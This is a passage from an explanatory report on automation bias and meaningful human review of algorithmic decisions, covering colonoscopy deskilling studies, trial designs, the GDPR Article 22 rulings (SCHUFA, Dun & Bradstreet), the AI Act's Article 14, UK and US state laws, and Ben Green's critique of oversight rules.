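The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they might also have differed from ordinary citizens before the scandal, or have been careful about how their answers looked. If the scandal was the reason, the effect could fade over time.

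An overall override rate can hide selective adherence. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 500 people from a minority and 500 from the majority, and officials clear 100 of the minority and 300 of the majority. They have corrected 40% of the errors, which may look respectable, but 400 people from the minority remain under suspicion, compared with 200 from the majority. To notice this difference, an agency would have to break down its overrides by group, as researchers did for Kentucky's bail judges.

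### Polish doctors before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed when the marks were switched off.

Four Polish centres introduced the AI software in late 2021, after which it ran on randomly scheduled days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

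Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed, so the growths they missed may mainly have been less dangerous ones, but advanced adenomas are too rare for the study to settle this.

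A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes at the same time. One large change was Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that a heavier workload could explain the result. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

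The patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The result held after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that other differences probably remained. The study also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing.

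The results with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 colonoscopies where the software was on, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. If reliance on the software's marks were the only change, doctors should have done at least as well with the marks as they did before the software was introduced. A change in patients or workload would lower the detection rate both with and without the software.

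### Later studies of doctors' skill

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in Norway. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

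| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After adjustment, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before first using it. The margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the study does not rule out a loss like the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden some harm caused by the software.

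The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a decline could disappear once the software is gone. A doctor who expects marks on most days might search less actively on the days without them, then search as before once the marks stop appearing altogether.

A three-year Japanese study found that doctors did not get worse at detecting adenomas without AI. A published letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and also found more large adenomas. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so the patients may have differed in ways the researchers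 did not measure, but the finding is a good reason to count dangerous growths separately.

The benefit of AI may also wear off during a single day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three procedures of the day and 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at around 40% all day. Doctors may have tired of the alerts, although the hospital may have scheduled different patients later in the day.

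### Measuring a reviewer who changes

Most trials of AI assistance treat the reviewer as unchanging. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour. It proposes comparing people with different histories of using a tool. The figures below are invented.

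| History with the tool | Cases judged correctly on day 100 |
|---|---|
| Never used it | 70% |
| Uses it for the first time on day 100 | 80% |
| Has used it every day, including day 100 | 76% |
| Used it every day until day 99, but not on day 100 | 64% |

The immediate effect is the gain from first use, here 10 points (80 − 70). The habituation effect is the difference between a regular user and a first-time user, here −4 (76 − 80). These two effects add up to the global effect, here 6 points (76 − 70), which is what an employer would gain by adopting the tool permanently. The skilling effect is the difference between someone who has just lost the tool and someone who never had it, here −6 (64 − 70).

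Many trials instead give a person the tool for some cases and withhold it for the rest. In this example, such a trial would compare accuracy of about 76% with about 64%. The measured benefit would be up to 12 points, twice the true one, because using the tool had made the person worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same concern about earlier colonoscopy trials. In their own data, AI appears to improve detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the lower figure comes from doctors working without AI after they had already been using it.

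To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign some people to have the tool throughout and some never to have it. Others would start or stop on staggered dates. This design can require more participants for equally precise results, and an employer would have to withhold the tool from some staff for the whole trial. The Polish and Norwegian studies had no group of doctors who went without AI over the same period, so neither can fully separate the effect of AI from other changes over time.

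### Showing how reliable an answer is

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America. Explanations can also make review worse. Britain's financial regulator found that people who saw a credit model's exact rule caught fewer of its errors.

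Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested reliability signals on 72 physicians trained in using AI. The physicians judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three different language models.

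The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Because the group saw both signals together, the trial cannot show which one helped. Besides indicating uncertainty, the traffic light gave physicians a second opinion from a panel of models. If all three models made the same mistake, a green light might make a physician even less likely to question it.

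### Deciding first, giving reasons and planting errors

Another approach is to have reviewers make their own decision before they see the software's. PRAIM's safety net works this way, and radiologists still changed their assessment after about half of the alerts. The study did not randomize the order, so it cannot show how many more mistakes they would have made if the alert had come first.

Reviewers who decide before seeing the software's advice save no time on the first reading. PRAIM limited the extra time by showing alerts on fewer than 1% of scans. The advice can also come too late, as it did at first in Penda's clinics.

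Employers could also require reviewers to give a reason for every decision. Polish job centres required reasons only for overrides. Requiring them in every case would stop agreement from being the easier choice, but it would slow reviewers down. With one extra minute of writing per file, the doctor in the insurance example could read about 43 files a day instead of 48. Reviewers may also start pasting in stock reasons without thinking. A trial could compare reasons for every decision, reasons only for overrides and no reasons at all, and measure both errors and time. The field experiment that encouraged loan officers to question AI recommendations offers some support for a milder version of this idea.

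Planting known errors among real cases would let an employer measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. It could also keep reviewers alert, since any case might be a test. Someone would have to remove the planted cases before they affected a patient or claimant.

Planted errors are more practical for checking a whole department than for judging one employee, because measuring one person takes a long time. If a reviewer catches about half of all errors, it takes roughly 100 planted errors to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. With one planted error per 100 cases, the reviewer would have to get through 10,000 cases. That would take 200 hours for a radiologist who reads 50 mammograms an hour, and more than 200 working days for the doctor with 48 files a day.

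### From experiments to daily work

Experiments with planted errors do not reliably show how often wrong advice misleads people in a particular hospital or office. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

The mix of cases in experiments also differs from that in practice. Advice was wrong in 30% of the scans in the mammography experiment and in half of the cases given to physicians in the flawed-advice group. People who see that many errors may become suspicious, while those who see one a month may stop looking for them. Disease can also be far more common in experiments than in real life. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half the women whose scans were used had cancer, compared with about 6 in 1,000 found at screening in the MASAI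 trial. Most randomized studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, so the doctor could not ask the patient another question.

Real workplaces also have colleagues, procedures and consequences, which may make people more careful or more obedient. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment in American college admissions, found little sign of obedience. It covered 19,545 applications to a selective university in 2022. Two similarly accurate models scored each applicant from 1 to 10 and disagreed on 73% of them. Admissions officers saw one score, chosen at random. They did not see whether the other model disagreed, so the experiment did not test whether showing uncertainty helps.

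Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point increase would mean about a quarter more admissions.

The officers may have ignored the scores, or used them but discounted small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as a recommendation, and no score led to automatic rejection. Officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read. Staff who must justify every departure from a score might behave differently. Experience can also weaken a score's influence. Lee and colleagues cite research in which Virginia judges relied less on risk scores over time.

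College admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment could measure whether a score changed decisions but not whether officers caught its mistakes. Allegheny's faulty risk scores provided something closer to a test with known errors under real working conditions, and the child-protection workers there avoided many of the mistakes.

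## What the law counts as a human decision

Courts and regulators often have to determine whether a person made a decision or merely signed it. The answer can affect whether the decision was lawful and what explanation the person affected can demand. Experiments can measure how many errors a reviewer catches, but courts and regulators rarely have such figures.

### Article 22

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The article covers fixed rules as well as machine learning, so it would apply to software like Michigan's MiDAS.

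Under the GDPR, an organisation may make a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception so that an organisation could rely on it even where an employee could have made the decision.

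The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations an incentive to have someone click "confirm" and then argue that a person was involved. Under European regulators' guidelines, an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement" (quoted by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, 2025).

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

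SCHUFA is a German company that sells banks and other businesses a score for how likely a consumer is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose which facts it had used or how much each counted, saying these were trade secrets. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

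OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in 2020. She took the authority to court in Wiesbaden, and that court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) answered by going through the conditions in Article 22:

1. **Was there a decision?** The regulation does not define the word, but its preamble says a decision "may include a measure" that significantly affects someone. The judges held that this was broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
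2. **Was it based solely on automated processing?** The judges looked at how SCHUFA produced the score, and nobody disputed that it did so automatically. What a bank employee did afterwards was irrelevant to this condition.
3. **Did it significantly affect OQ?** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies for a loan, an insufficient score leads the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The score therefore had a significant effect, even though the bank sent the refusal.

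The judges concluded that a score counts as a decision when the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it. They were also worried about a gap in the law. If the bank alone made a decision, OQ would have a right to an explanation but could not get one, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a German legal blog, points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while another investigates them and refuses 60. The same score could be a decision at the first bank and only one piece of evidence at the second. The company that calculates the score might not know how each bank uses it, and the judges set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

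A high refusal rate does not prove that staff relied on the score, since they may have investigated every low-scoring applicant and agreed with it. To distinguish this from rubber-stamping, a court would need evidence of how staff worked, such as which files they opened and how long they spent on them.

Under the ruling, SCHUFA can still produce credit scores if one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception, according to the National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring*. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulated how businesses use a score and not how an agency creates it.

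### A €10 phone contract and the right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because, according to an automated credit check, she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, told her little except that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even indicated that her credit was very good.

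An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to court again. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive the data used about her, the formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. For example, a company might tell an applicant that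 it would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

A company also cannot refuse to explain just because it calls its method a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access if this would reveal a trade secret.

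The Dutch regulator has since drafted guidance on what counts as an adequate explanation. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation* reports that, in the draft, the regulator considers simple rules and small decision trees explainable. The regulator says nobody can yet adequately explain large neural networks, so organisations that use them for such decisions are unlikely to meet their obligations.

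The ruling concerns decisions without meaningful human involvement. If a bank can show that an employee really made the decision, the customer may lose this particular right to an explanation, even if the employee relied partly on a score the customer cannot check.

### Regulators' tests of human involvement

The Dutch authority published its final guidance on human intervention in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The table is based on the more detailed consultation draft.

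| | Suggests a human decision | Suggests a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The reviewer can consider facts the software lacks and contact the person if necessary | The reviewer sees an abstract number, such as a risk score of 0.5, without context |
| Time | The reviewer has enough time for a decision of this seriousness | The employer sets a daily quota that leaves too little time |
| Authority | The reviewer can reject or correct the output without fear of punishment | The reviewer has permission to disagree but in practice cannot, or expects trouble for it |
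| Competence | The reviewer broadly understands how the software works and when it is likely to be wrong | The reviewer has no training or has learned that the software is better than people |
| Checks | The employer sometimes plants a wrong output to see whether reviewers notice | Nobody examines what reviewers do |

The draft recommends that employers count overrides, but only as a starting point for further investigation. It also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the software, which fairly describes what happened in Polish job centres. The draft is not a checklist and sets no minimum time per case. Most of these tests concern conditions that an employer can change, so a reviewer who approves everything is not necessarily lazy.

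According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, an Austrian court ruled in 2023 that an organisation had to train and instruct its staff not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, goes further and recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's advice, their organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions. In May 2026 it also published a self-assessment form, the *Checklist on human intervention of ADM*, but an organisation cannot use this to prove that it has complied with the law.

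The Dutch tax authority shows how hard it can be to pass such tests. In August 2025, the regulator urged it to draw up a plan for testing its automated selection tools against Article 22, five years after condemning its use of nationality data in the childcare benefits model. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) says that a person selected by software may face significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention. According to the tax authority's published response (Belastingdienst), one of the regulator's concerns was that such intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the authority could not yet demonstrate that it did. An organisation that keeps no record of what its reviewers do may therefore have difficulty showing that it complies, even if they do their jobs well.

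### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 gives rights to the person whom a decision affects. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead tells companies how to build "high-risk" AI systems. These include many systems for assessing people's credit or their eligibility for public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
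- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, an additional rule requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

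None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The law was published on 24 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit and benefits, now have until 2 December 2027. AI embedded in products that already have their own EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028.

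The delay happened partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mostly provided more time and left the Act's underlying problems in place.

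Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but knowing about the bias may not reduce it much. Training in how to evaluate AI output did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from flawed chatbot advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, criticises Article 14 for focusing on the companies that supply AI and paying too little attention to design and working conditions as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier that adds an override button has no control over whether a bank gives its staff 200 files a day.

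The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules people have written. Article 14 might therefore not cover a points score like Poland's, or the averaging that caused so much harm in Michigan and Australia, though Article 22 does not exclude such software.

### The UK's 2025 data law

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, including Article 22, until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with new rules that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the outcome. Ministers may issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

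This definition is clearer than the EU's, but it has weaker consequences. Under EU law, a significant decision without meaningful human involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies. In Britain such decisions are now generally lawful if the organisation tells the people affected and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

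A British lender can therefore let software refuse applicants and have a person review only the cases of those who object. If the software refuses 10,000 people and 2% of them ask for a review, an employee looks at 200 cases and nobody looks at the other 9,800. As with insurance appeals, the people who object may not be the ones the software treated wrongly.

British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU issued it after Britain left the EU. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, has consulted on draft guidance about the new rules.

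### US state laws on insurance refusals

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but several states now require a clinician to make certain health insurance refusals.

| State | In effect since | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Only a physician or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, after considering the patient's history and circumstances |
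| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make such a refusal "wholly or partly" |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal individually and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

These laws are more specific than Article 22 about who must decide and, in California, what that person must consider. California also forbids insurers to use AI tools that base a determination solely on data about a group of patients. A doctor who signed a batch of refusals without opening the files, as ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna did, would have trouble showing that they met California's or Arizona's standard. But none of the three laws sets a minimum time for a review, and patients cannot easily find out how long theirs took.

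The state laws also do not cover many patients, because federal law largely exempts Medicare and health plans that employers fund themselves. They would therefore not govern the use of nH Predict in Medicare Advantage or refusals in the WISeR pilot, where federal rules require a clinician's involvement instead. This may change, because Congress was considering AI legislation when the health research organisation KFF reviewed the existing protections in May 2026 (KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026)).

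### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that staff may use their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green doubts that people can provide the protection these policies rely on.

Green argues that such rules can also do harm. Suppose an agency wants to use a tool that is too inaccurate to be allowed to decide alone. If the agency adds a human reviewer, the law treats the tool as advice. If the reviewer then catches few errors, the public gets almost the same decisions as the tool would have made alone, along with a misleading assurance that someone is checking them.

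The reviewer may also take the blame because their name is on the decision, even though managers chose the tool and set the workload, and a supplier built the tool. Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, raised this problem at a 2024 event. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites their discussion when it warns that human intervention can become "a band-aid on a process that is already fundamentally broken". SCHUFA told OQ that its clients made the decisions, which shows how a company that supplies a score can use human involvement to disclaim responsibility.

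Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and approve or reject it. In a related recommendation, Australia's Robodebt commission called for independent experts to be able to examine agencies' algorithms.

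The main difficulty is that such proof requires large, expensive trials. Even the Colorado child-protection trial was too small to settle whether the tool affected removals. If small agencies had to run trials on that scale, they might never adopt a useful tool and would keep relying on unaided staff, who have never had to prove that they make good decisions.

An agency could still run a smaller test before it relies on its review process, by giving reviewers a set of old cases with planted errors. The test could reveal that reviewers catch almost none of the errors, but it would not show whether the tool helps people in the long run.

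### Reasons for human review besides accuracy

Human review might be worth having even if it does not reduce errors. Respondents to the Dutch authority's consultation on its draft argued that human judgment protects people's dignity and makes room for exceptions (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst*, 2025). They also shared part of Green's concern, asking how to prevent responsibility from falling on the individual reviewer.

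The argument from exceptions is the easiest to test. The Dutch draft describes software that draws the wrong conclusion when an address field is empty because the person's address is protected for their safety. Suppose this applies to 5 of every 1,000 applicants, and reviewers approve all five but wrongly refuse six others whom the software had right. Errors then rise from five to six. A society might still prefer this arrangement, because the software alone would refuse the same vulnerable people every time, whereas the reviewers' mistakes fall on different people. It could also correct how the software handles empty address fields.

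Dignity is harder to measure. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want to put their case to a person who can understand it and respond. Keith Magnuson was angry about being refused spinal injections partly because he believed no person had considered his case. A signature from someone who never opened the file does not give a patient that consideration, so the argument from dignity supports only careful review.

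Human review can also keep someone accountable. A court can ask an official to give reasons, as Judge McMahon's court did in the case about humanities grants, but it cannot usefully question a chatbot. Holding the official accountable is fair only if they could have decided differently. Otherwise, the managers who chose the system should answer for it, whether or not a person reviewed its output. These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they do not justify adopting a tool that would be unacceptable without one.

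### Two minutes, a score and a right to disagree

Suppose a woman applies to a city office for a hardship grant. Software gives her application 31 points out of 100, without reasons, and the office normally refuses anything below 40. A clerk may approve the grant despite the score, but has two minutes for each case, and the woman's file would take eight minutes to read.

| Test | Probable result |
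|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | If clerks almost always refuse applicants below 40, the decision is probably solely automated. The office would need a law that authorises it or another exception |
| EU, Article 14 | It does not apply until December 2027. The right to disagree would then meet one requirement, but a bare score is hard to interpret correctly |
| UK, 2025 Act | The clerk's involvement is probably not meaningful. The office could still use the system if it told her and offered a proper review, unless it relied on sensitive data such as her health |
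| California, if a doctor were refusing her medical care | The refusal would be unlawful if the doctor had not considered her medical history |
| Green's proposal | The office could not start until it had shown that clerks catch wrong scores |

The clerk has formal authority, but that does not decide the outcome of any of these tests. If the office allowed 10 minutes per case and gave reasons for each score, clerks might begin to approve 30 of every 100 low-scoring applications. It would then be hard to argue that the score determined the outcome. The office would still need to check whether those 30 applications should have been approved.
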